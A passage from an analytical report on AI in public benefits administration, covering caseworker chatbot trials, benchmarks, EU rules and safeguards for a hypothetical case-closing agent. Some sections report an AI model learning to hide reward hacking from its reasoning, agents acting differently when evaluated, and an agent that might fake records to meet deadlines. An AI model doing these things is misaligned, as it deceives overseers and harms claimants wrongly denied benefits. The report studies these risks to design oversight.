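| Hard (20) | 22% | 68% | 13% | 17% |
| All 35 | 38% | 73% | 18.5% | 36% |

For easy questions, the calculation is

(75 − 29.7) ÷ (85.4 − 29.7) = 0.81

A chatbot that is right 75% of the time would make caseworkers slightly worse at easy questions and much better at hard ones. The estimate for easy questions is rough because it is based on only four of them.

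The table also gives a sense of what a human check adds. Take 1,000 questions like these 35 and a chatbot that gets 850 of them right. Caseworkers would correct about 28 of its 150 mistakes, but they would also reject or misapply about 230 of its right answers:

850 − 230 + 28 = 648

That is well above the 380 they would get right alone but still far short of the 850 they would get right by copying the chatbot every time.

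The caseworkers could barely tell how accurate their chatbot was. Their estimates of its accuracy had a correlation of 0.04 with its real accuracy, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. They reported following about 70% of its suggestions, and neither the chatbot's quality nor their experience with it during the test significantly affected how often they agreed with it.

Officials who specialise in SNAP would presumably catch more errors than these caseworkers, who cover many programmes. Only 4% of the caseworkers said they were very familiar with the material. The score also gives every mistake equal weight, though a family wrongly told that it does not qualify can lose months of food assistance.

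### Advice that fits what the reviewer already thinks

Some early experiments on automated advice tested for automation bias, a tendency to trust a computer over contrary evidence. Participants judging teachers were no more likely to follow an algorithm's prediction than a human expert's. They were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance, from either source, when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. A later experiment with 1,345 civil servants did not find this pattern. It took place soon after a scandal over a discriminatory algorithm in childcare benefits, and the scandal may have made officials more careful.

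*'Just like I thought'* (2023) reports that frontline officials trusted AI recommendations that confirmed their professional judgment. In a benefit office, a reviewer who already suspects a claimant could easily accept a false fraud alert. Michigan's false fraud findings, many of which involved staff, are consistent with this but don't show what those staff were thinking.

There is no well-tested cure. Gosciak and colleagues discuss three:

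- **Warnings** about a chatbot's limits have had little effect in other settings and may make people distrust its correct answers too.
- **Confidence scores** help less when the person and the model tend to make the same mistakes.
- **Quotations from the policy manual** let a caseworker check the answer, but only if the caseworker has the time and inclination to read them. In this experiment, 37% of participants failed a question designed to test whether they were reading carefully.

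The researchers are now testing quotations. They also suggest that caseworkers should perhaps not use a chatbot at all for the most consequential questions, such as those about eligibility. That would protect people from bad advice where it does the most harm, but it would also give up the large gains on hard questions, many of which are about eligibility.

### An AI assistant that everyone liked

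*Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial with officials who decide cases. When someone in Colorado claims unemployment benefits after quitting a job, an adjudicator often has to ask the worker or the employer for more detail. The researchers built an AI tool that suggests topics and drafts these questions. Eight adjudicators worked through 200 past claims, using the tool in alternate weeks, and produced 788 drafts. Quality reviewers compared pairs of drafts without knowing who or what had written them.

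All eight adjudicators called the tool useful, but it saved an average of four seconds per claim, which could easily be chance. The reviewers had no clear preference for the drafts written with its help. The adjudicators asked slightly more questions with the tool, an average of 4.3 instead of 3.8.

Reviewers preferred the AI's unedited drafts to the questions Colorado had originally sent in 54% of comparisons, and preferred the originals in 31%. They also preferred the questions adjudicators wrote unaided during the trial to the originals, by 56% to 26%. The adjudicators may have been unusually skilled, or they may have taken more care because they had no backlog and knew that somebody was watching. Without the unaided group, the state could easily have judged the tool a success and credited it with an improvement that adjudicators also made without it.

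The tool may help weaker adjudicators. Two of them said it often gave them new topics, and reviewers strongly preferred the drafts these two wrote with it. But the researchers grouped people by what each adjudicator thought of the tool, and two people are too few to be sure.

The AI model was also small, with 8 billion parameters, because the claimants' data had to stay on servers the state controlled. Models in late 2026 are far more capable and might have saved more time, but privacy rules and slow procurement may leave many benefit offices using models well behind the best available.

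### Europe's rules on human review

The EU's AI Act relies heavily on human review. It classes AI as "high-risk" when public authorities use it to decide who gets essential benefits, or to reduce, withdraw or reclaim them. The people overseeing such a system must be able to understand its limits, override it and stop it, and its design must help them stay aware of the risk of relying on it too much.

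These duties will not apply to systems in this category until 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. They were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in an amending law published nine days before that date, according to Cooley's *Digital AI omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*. Some other parts of the Act, including its bans on certain AI practices, already apply, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

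The delay gives agencies time to find out whether their reviewers can do what the Act expects. The Los Angeles caseworkers could override any suggestion, but when a suggestion was wrong, they answered correctly less than a fifth of the time. An agency could test its own reviewers by putting known errors in their practice cases and counting how many they catch.

### What AI does in benefit offices now

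US states already use AI to process documents, look for fraud and check eligibility, according to an assessment by the nonprofit Code for America cited in *Building and Governing AI Systems* (2026). Maryland has contracted with Anthropic for an assistant to help residents apply for food, health and cash benefits. The assistant will also help caseworkers verify documents, in a programme whose staff handle more than 150,000 documents a month by hand.

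In May 2026, Code for America and Anthropic announced the SNAP Policy Navigator. It answers caseworkers' specific questions from federal regulations, state manuals and policy directives, according to Route Fifty's *Anthropic and nonprofit partner to streamline benefits administration with AI* (2026). Magesh and colleagues report that the Social Security Administration uses AI to flag possible errors in disability decisions and to group similar claims for review. In India, the ASHA platform phones beneficiaries to ask about their rations.

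As described, these systems answer questions, read documents, make recommendations or collect reports, and none closes a case on its own. But *Building and Governing AI Systems* notes that a caseworker, an applicant or an automated process may act on the output. If a fraud alert automatically freezes a payment before anyone reads it, the software has in effect made the decision, as Michigan's did.

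Few studies have measured results in live use. Nava PBC, which developed the chatbot that inspired the Los Angeles experiment, also reports a 14-week pilot of the chatbot with 61 caseworkers. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* summarises the two studies together and reports that the chatbot improved accuracy by 40% on average. That figure appears to come from the experiment, where accuracy rose from 49% to 70%, a relative gain of a little over 40%. The experiment used suggestions that experts had checked in advance, so the 40% does not show that clients in the pilot got better advice. Use of the chatbot tended to decline over the course of the pilot.

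### Missouri's phone queue

Even a mediocre AI could improve on some benefit offices. *Due Process on Hold* (Daw, Pache and Zhou, 2026) describes a federal court case about Missouri's SNAP call centres, where applicants had to phone for a required interview. Nearly half of all denials were for procedural reasons such as a missed interview. Some applicants called ten or twenty times without getting through, and callers abandoned 32% of the calls that reached the interview queue. The judge ruled that the system violated applicants' right to due process.

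The queue also fed itself. Someone who gives up on a shop may go elsewhere, but someone who needs food assistance has to call again. If 32% of callers abandon each attempt and all of them keep redialling until they get through, each completed call takes on average

1 ÷ (1 − 0.32) = 1.47

attempts. Standard staffing formulas assume that people who hang up do not return, so they underestimate how many staff a benefit office needs. Missouri had 200 to 300 staff for all its calls and estimated that it needed more than 400 for interviews alone.

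An AI phone agent could answer simple enquiries and free staff for interviews. It could not simply take over the interviews, because call-centre staff who deal with eligibility must belong to the merit-based civil service. A wrong answer from the AI could send callers back into the queue or make them miss a deadline, so the time saved on the first call would overstate the benefit.

AI can also help recipients. Guarino's *Using AI to help SNAP recipients diagnose and restore lost benefits* describes an app that detects when an expected SNAP deposit has not arrived and immediately alerts the recipient. It then helps them find the agency's notice and work out what to fix, so that they don't reapply unnecessarily. This covers the first steps of a complaint, where many people drop out. It does not help people an office turned away when they first applied, because they were not yet receiving deposits.

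### Medicaid's new work checks

The next large test of US eligibility systems begins in January 2027, when new Medicaid work requirements take effect. States are spending millions on eligibility systems and verification tools, according to Governing's *Medicaid Work Requirements Are Becoming an IT Challenge for States* (2026). *Trump's Medicaid Work Rules Force States To Scrap Plans and Rework Systems* (Pradhan and Liss, 2026) reports that the detailed federal rules upended months of that work in June 2026.

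In November the federal government offered states an optional grace period. Until 30 June 2027, states that take it can test and improve their systems without denying or ending coverage for otherwise eligible people who fail the work check, according to Landi (2026) in *Trump administration delays enforcement of Medicaid work requirements for six months*. A state could use this time to list everyone its system would have cut off and investigate a random sample before anybody loses coverage, which few earlier programmes had the chance to do.

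Better software would not solve every problem with these checks. For the first year, federal rules let a state take a person's word that they are unable to work, but at least six states are demanding documents immediately, according to Fortune's *Trump's new Medicaid rules will kick in, and GOP states are tougher* (2026). Someone too ill to work may be unable to afford the doctor's visit that would prove it, and an AI that reads documents perfectly would still correctly record the proof as missing.

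### How well models know the rules

Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench* (2026) tests models on SNAP questions that an applicant or recipient might ask. Vals AI wrote 459 scenarios and grades the answers against points that policy experts have checked. As of 12 October 2026, Claude Opus 5 had the best score, 76.9%. The best of the 12 models in the firm's June study scored 68.1%.

Newer models were not always better. GPT-6 Sol scored 56.6%, ten points below the older GPT-5.6 Sol. An office that upgrades its model therefore needs to test the new one on benefit questions.

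The June study also compared different ways of using the models. The average scores were:

| | Without web search | With web search |
|---|---|---|
| Single reply | 28.2% | 32.7% |
| Conversation | 52.7% | 58.4% |

Letting the model ask follow-up questions made the biggest difference, and helped far more than letting it search the web. A question such as "Am I eligible?" often has no right answer until somebody asks about income, age and household. A form or an AI that goes straight to a decision skips those questions.

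Vals AI's experts found three common sources of error. Models made mistakes about local procedures, such as how to rebook a missed interview at a particular office, because states often do not publish them. They were also less accurate on some recent changes in the law, especially those about immigrants' eligibility. Their accuracy fell when several rules interacted, as in calculating deductions for self-employment income, and Robodebt also made errors when earnings were irregular.

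Models scored lowest on questions about denials, averaging 41%, but there were only three such questions. On a broader set of 14 questions about denied or terminated benefits, they averaged 57%, close to their overall average. So it is too early to say that models are unusually bad at helping people contest a refusal.

Vals AI concludes that models are not accurate enough to answer SNAP questions unsupervised. That seems right for an agent that would act on its own answers, since even the best model fell short on nearly a quarter of the test. The comparison is less clear for someone deciding where to ask for help, because the benchmark includes no human score. Waits at state offices routinely exceed an hour. Claude Opus 5 took an average of 30 minutes and cost about $4 per question, which is slow for a chatbot but shorter than many phone queues.

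The strongest and weakest models in the June study tended to fail at the same stages of a SNAP case, though the weakest failed more often. If an office uses one model to check another, the checking model may therefore miss many of the other's mistakes.

### Missing laws, missing case notes

Other tests have found that models omit information, which a reviewer may find harder to spot than a false statement. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (2026) examined AI tools that search state laws on unemployment insurance. When asked which states let unemployed people keep their benefits while starting a business, the commercial tool Lexis+ AI found only six of the ten on the US Department of Labor's list. On another question, about deducting SNAP debts from unemployment benefits, one answer cited laws on SNAP recovery and child support that did not authorize such deductions, an error that could cost a claimant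 money.

A research system called STARA found state laws that the Department of Labor's report had missed. An evaluator who treated the report as complete would have marked those correct findings as errors.

Models can also struggle with complex case files. In *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026), researchers worked with a large Canadian child-welfare agency to see whether models could follow a family's progress through its case notes. The models could trace broad themes but could not correctly identify which notes were relevant to the family's goals, especially in complex cases. An agent closing a benefit case faces a similar task, because the decisive fact may be one line in a long file.

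An applicant's writing style may also affect a model's answer. Tests in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025) included one eligible and one ineligible person for each of 50 government benefits, and gave the model all the facts it needed. Models' answers could shift with the user's writing style. Those models are now more than a year old, but an agency can easily repeat the test by submitting the same facts in different styles. When Gosciak and colleagues changed a client's age or gender in ways that should not have affected the answer, caseworkers' accuracy did not change significantly.

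Agencies could instead have the model translate the rules into ordinary computer code, which people can check once and then apply to every case. Digital Government Hub's *AI-Powered Rules as Code* found that this worked best when the prompts were detailed and the policy logic was simple, and recommended that people review the results. The code would treat the same facts the same way, however an applicant phrased them. But it would also repeat any mistake in every case, as Robodebt's income averaging did.

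### A penalty that taught a model to keep quiet

Reviewers of an AI agent's decisions will rely partly on the agent's own explanations. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (2025) points out that when someone is refused benefits in California, the notice is often the only public explanation of how the office applied the rules. Offices will want to grade such explanations and may want to train agents to write better ones.

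AI models learn partly by trial and error, with a score for each attempt, and they sometimes engage in what researchers call reward hacking, finding shortcuts that earn a good score without doing the task properly. Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and that text can reveal a shortcut. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to this written reasoning.

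*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) on a model that mostly learned to stop mentioning its shortcuts. Words associated with reward hacking became 61% less common in the model's reasoning, while signs of reward hacking in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

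If the 26% rise in those signs means that shortcuts themselves rose by 26%, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start:

| | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |
| Total | 100 | 126 |

The total number of shortcuts rose by a quarter and the number of hidden ones quadrupled, but a count of only those mentioned in the model's output would have shown a 10% improvement.

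This was one small training run, and Google did not use it for any released model. Some evidence suggests that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning shortcuts, because in a comparable run where the scoring did not include the reasoning, the model kept mentioning them about as often as before. Google cites this as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

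Case notes differ from a model's private reasoning, and nobody has yet published a similar experiment in a benefit office, but the incentive would be much the same. If an office rewards an agent for notes that show no skipped steps, the agent can earn the reward by checking every document or by leaving any skipped documents out of the notes. Jharkhand's ration customers had a similar reason to sign for grain they never received. Only evidence from outside the record, such as the applicant's account or the original document, would show whether the agent had checked the documents.

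## Monitoring and correcting an AI agent that handles benefit cases

Nobody seems to have published a study of an AI agent that closes benefit cases on its own, so this example is hypothetical. An agency's agent checks whether people still qualify for benefits and closes 20,000 cases a month, 1,000 of them (5%) wrongly. Each person whose case is closed loses $300 a month.

A single fault causes 300 of the errors. When the agent reads payslips from one payroll company, it mistakes the year-to-date total for the month's pay. In June, someone who earns $900 a month therefore appears to earn $5,400 and loses the benefit.

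### What each check would find

| Check | Result in one month | Wrongful closures corrected |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's log | 20,000 closures, each with a plausible reason | 0 |
| Complaints | 100 complaints about wrongful closures | 50 |
| Staff read every file | 580 cases reopened | 200 |
| Staff fully recheck 400 random closures | 20 errors | 20 |

In the payslip cases, the log records "income over the limit" as the reason, with a figure that matches the payslip. An official could still use the log to look for sudden changes, such as a jump in closures for excess income.

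The complaints row assumes, as before, that a tenth of the people affected complain and that half of them succeed.

The third row shows what would happen if staff caught one wrongful closure in five, roughly what the Los Angeles caseworkers managed when their chatbot was wrong, and mistakenly reopened 2% of the correct closures, or 380 cases. A manager would see that staff had overturned 2.9% of the agent's decisions, but about two-thirds of the reopened cases would belong to people who no longer qualify. At five minutes a file, this review would take about 1,670 hours a month, or 11 full-time staff.

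For the random rechecks, an official gets the original documents and phones the person before looking at the agent's note. The margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 400) = 0.021

or about 2 percentage points either way. The agency can conclude that it wrongly closes between about 570 and 1,430 cases a month. The rechecks directly help only 20 people, fewer than the complaints do. But about six of those 20 would have lost their benefits because of the payslip fault, which is enough to prompt a search for the rest.

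The rechecks have to use evidence from outside the agent's file. If the true error rate were 5% and officials who read only that file recognised half of the errors, they would estimate a rate of 2.5%, give or take 1.5 points. They would then be wrongly confident that the rate was below 5%.

### Eight safeguards

None of the evidence below comes from AI agents that close cases. "Direct" means a benefit programme has used the safeguard or something very close to it. "By analogy" means the evidence shows the problem but not that the remedy works.

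1. **Count wrongful denials as well as improper payments.** The 1,000 wrongful closures would look like a saving of $300,000 a month. Australia's government similarly counted false Robodebts as savings. SNAP audits, which sample denials as well as payments, are direct evidence that a government can count both. They don't show that counting is enough to reduce wrongful denials, since states face much weaker penalties for those than for payment errors.

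2. **Confirm receipt from a source the agent does not write.** The evidence is direct for payments. Jharkhand's shop records overstated what families received, while bank records and phone calls in Telangana showed who had been paid. For eligibility decisions, the agency could compare the agent's notes with the original documents. That is by analogy, partly from the Google training run in which a model learned to stop mentioning its shortcuts.

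3. **Sample most heavily where failure is likeliest.** In Jharkhand, most of the harm from fingerprint checks fell on the 23% of households with no linked Aadhaar number. Suppose that 2,000 of the agency's closures rely on payslips and that 400 of these are wrong. If officials recheck 200 payslip closures and 200 others, they should find about 47 errors instead of 20. After weighting, the margin of error on the overall rate is only slightly wider, at 2.3 points instead of 2.1. This is by analogy, because Jharkhand's officials never drew such a sample.

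4. **Keep paying while a dispute is open.** West Bengal let people keep their rations while they appealed against removal from the voter roll. That is a direct precedent, but nobody has published its effects. It would do nothing for the 900 people who lose benefits wrongly and never complain, so the agency should also warn people before closing a case and give them time to reply.

5. **Limit the pace of bulk closures and set a rate at which they stop.** Suppose a software update makes 30% of the agent's closures wrong. If it works through the whole month's cases overnight, 6,000 people wrongly lose benefits. If it can close only 1,000 a day, and staff recheck 100 of those before letting it continue, 300 people do. The agency could stop the agent whenever at least 11 of 100 rechecked closures are wrong. At the usual 5% error rate, that would happen by chance about once in 87 checks, but at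 15% it would happen nine times in ten. The evidence is by analogy. Andhra Pradesh introduced smartcards slowly and did better than Jharkhand, but the two states differed in many other ways.

6. **Group complaints by cause and correct everyone affected.** About 30 of the 100 complaints would come from the payslip fault. Handled one at a time, they would restore benefits to 15 people. A search for payslips from that payroll company could restore all 300. The evidence is direct, because US states searched their records in this way after the Medicaid error.

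7. **Let someone other than the deciding agent hear appeals.** A second copy of the agent would probably misread the payslip in the same way, and Vals AI's results suggest that a different model might too. A human can also defer to a wrong suggestion. The appeal officer should therefore look at the payslip and hear from the person before reading the agent's explanation. This is by analogy, since the Los Angeles experiment did not test whether that order helps.

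8. **Keep the earlier state so that actions can be undone.** In Telangana, two women who won their cases in court still had to wait for new ration cards. An agency could instead save each case as it stood before closure, with its documents, deadlines and payment schedule, and reopen it in one step. It would also have to pay the missed benefits, which a restored file does not do by itself. The evidence is by analogy.

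The stop rate in the fifth safeguard detects only a change for the worse. An agency that sets the stop rate at 11% still tolerates the existing 5%, so it should lower the stop rate as it fixes known faults.

### What a more capable agent changes

An agent could notice that a payslip looks odd, phone the person, discuss it in their own language and reopen the case, whereas a fingerprint reader can only accept or reject a print. The agent could also help repair its own mistakes. Once an official has identified the payslip fault, the agent could search years of files for it within hours.

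Calls before closure would miss many people. In Telangana, the call centre completed interviews with 47.8% of the farmers it tried to reach. If the agent completed calls with the same share of 1,000 people it was about to cut off by mistake, and every completed call revealed the mistake, 522 wrongful closures would still go ahead. The agency would need a rule that an unanswered call is not a reason to close a case.

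An agent can also repeat one mistake across the whole caseload. If it misreads one payslip format, it will misread every payslip in that format, including when the same family reapplies. Clerks vary in the errors they make, so a family refused by one might be approved by another. The agent's consistent fault is easier to correct in bulk once somebody finds it, but until then it harms the same people each time they apply.

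The agent can also write a convincing record of a bad decision. Its note might give the income as $5,400, cite the correct rule and attach the payslip. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and cyber security agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, warns that agents' logs can also be so long and repetitive that reviewers struggle to find useful information.

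According to the same guidance, AI agents may change their behaviour while being evaluated. Telangana's officers also changed theirs, and farmers benefited because the officers did not know which farmers would get a call. An agent that could tell which cases staff would recheck might handle only those carefully. The agency should therefore choose which cases to recheck after the agent has finished the month's closures.

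### Microsoft's draft code and tasks that fail

On 14 September 2026, Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its MAI family of AI models. The draft requires a model to fail at its task if succeeding would meaningfully violate the code, according to *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second* (Hennis, 2026). *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) describes this as a response to concern that AI can go to dangerous lengths to finish a task. The draft also forbids models to hide their actions from human auditors. If a model delegates work to other AI systems, they must follow safety limits at least as strict as its own, according to *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code* (Gibson, 2026).

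Microsoft is not yet using the draft in training. It plans to publish a revised version towards the end of 2026 and use it for models developed from 2027, according to *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* (Woollacott, 2026).

A model that followed this rule would be safer in a benefit office. Suppose the agency tells its agent to finish all renewals by the end of the month, but 600 of them depend on documents the agent can't open. The agent could meet the deadline by guessing those people's incomes or recording that they never replied. Under Microsoft's draft, it should instead report that it could not finish.

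That still leaves 600 families without a decision. Their benefits could lapse at the end of the month even though the agent behaved exactly as Microsoft intended. Jharkhand's families without linked numbers were in a similar position, because the device correctly rejected their authentication and the dealer could not override it. The agency therefore has to decide in advance to keep existing recipients on benefits while staff take over their cases. At half an hour per case, the 600 cases would take 300 hours, or two full-time staff. New applicants have no existing payment to continue, so they would need a quick human decision or a temporary payment.

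The agency would have to arrange this because, as Hennis explains, Microsoft makes "operators", the organisations that deploy its models, responsible for using them appropriately. The code ranks first, the operator's policies second and users' preferences third. A model that followed this ranking might well carry out an unlawful calculation such as Robodebt's income averaging if the agency's policy required it and the illegality was not obvious. The code does not cover other companies' models that Microsoft hosts, so an agency would need to check which model its agent uses.

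### Official guidance on AI agents

The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence* covers many of the same safeguards:

| Safeguard | Closest advice in the Canadian guide |
|---|---|
| Count wrongful denials | Review error patterns and differences between groups |
| Confirm receipt from outside | Log actions in a system the agent can't change |
| Sample likely failures | Make occasional spot checks |
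| Keep paying during disputes | None |
| Limit pace and stop | Set rate limits and keep a stop switch outside the agent |
| Correct everyone affected | Reopen all affected cases, in a case study |
| Separate appeals | None |
| Keep the earlier state | Make actions reversible where feasible |

The two gaps may be smaller in practice, because the guide also tells departments to check whether Canada's separate directive on automated decisions applies.

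Storing the agent's notes in a log it can't change protects them from later editing, but doesn't correct notes that were false when written. The Canadian guide also recommends recording each use of a software tool, with the time and outcome. These records are better evidence than the agent's notes if the surrounding software creates them. If the agent notes that it read a payslip but the document system shows that it never opened the file, an official has a specific discrepancy to investigate. A record that the agent did open the file would not show that it read the figure correctly.

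In one of the guide's case studies, an agent meant only to draft replies to service requests starts closing them during a surge in demand, because the ticketing system can automatically mark a request as resolved after certain replies. The guide recommends blocking status changes, pausing the agent if it attempts one, and letting staff easily reopen any affected request. A benefit agency would have to look for similar links in its own systems. An agent with no power to close cases might still send a letter that starts a deadline, after which older software closes the case.

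Neither the Canadian guide nor the cyber agencies' guidance would support letting the hypothetical agency's AI agent close cases alone. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. The Canadian guide says a person should confirm any action that changes a record, unless the impact is demonstrably low and the action is trivially reversible. Closing a benefit case would not meet that exception, because even though staff could reopen the case with one click, a family that has missed a month's rent may already have lost its home.

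However, requiring human approval for every closure would again leave the 11 staff spending five minutes on each file and catching one error in five. The Canadian guide acknowledges that reviewers get tired and asks departments to plan staffing for this work. The cyber agencies suggest having several agents approve moderate-stakes actions and having a human also approve high-stakes ones, but the agents could all misread the same payslip.

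In June 2026, Australia's Digital Transformation Agency (2026) announced an addition on AI agents to the government's technical standard for AI. The government requires agencies to make people accountable for decisions that result from AI agents, and to monitor the agents continuously. It suggests watching for agents that drift from their goals or exceed their permissions, tools that fail, and unusually heavy use of computing power. The payslip fault might not trigger any of these alarms, because the agent is pursuing the right goal, has permission to open the payslip and uses software that works. The standard's monitoring requirements do not include asking the people affected whether a decision was right.

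### Fraud, workload and accuracy

Paying people during disputes costs money. Suppose that 2% of the people whose cases the agent correctly closed dispute the decision, and that each dispute takes two months. The agency then pays

380 × $600 = $228,000

to people who no longer qualify, in order to keep $60,000 flowing to the 100 who complain and do qualify. That is nearly four dollars misspent for every dollar that protects someone. Still, $228,000 is only about 4% of what the correct closures save in a single month, and deciding disputes in two weeks would reduce it to about $57,000. The protection seems worth that, since an eligible family can go hungry within days. The case would be weaker if organised fraudsters filed disputes in bulk, and the agency would need the power to freeze a payment when it had separate evidence of a stolen identity.

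The agency can spare the staff for the rechecks. At an hour each, 400 a month would occupy fewer than three full-time staff. If staff used to spend half an hour on each of the 20,000 closures, the agent has freed about 67 people, and the rechecks use 4% of the time saved. The agency will need some of the other freed staff to answer complaints and take over tasks the agent cannot finish.

A harder objection is that the agent may already be better than the staff it replaced. If staff would have got 8% of the same closures wrong, the agent spares 600 people a month from a wrongful closure, and an agency that switched it off after discovering its 5% error rate would do harm. To find out, the agency could randomly assign some cases to staff and recheck both groups the same way. By the sample-size formula used for Jharkhand, distinguishing 5% from 8% takes about 1,050 rechecks in each group. At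 400 rechecks a month in total, this would take a little over five months. The Government of Canada similarly recommends that human experts occasionally do an agent's tasks for comparison.

An agent that makes fewer mistakes per decision than staff can still cut off more people, because its reviews cost less and can be run more often. Suppose staff review 10,000 eligible people once a year and wrongly end benefits for 2% of them, while an agent reviews them every quarter and wrongly ends benefits for 1% each time. Staff would wrongly cut off 200 people a year, and the agent nearly 400. In Indiana, too, the programme with the most frequent checks lost the largest share of its recipients.
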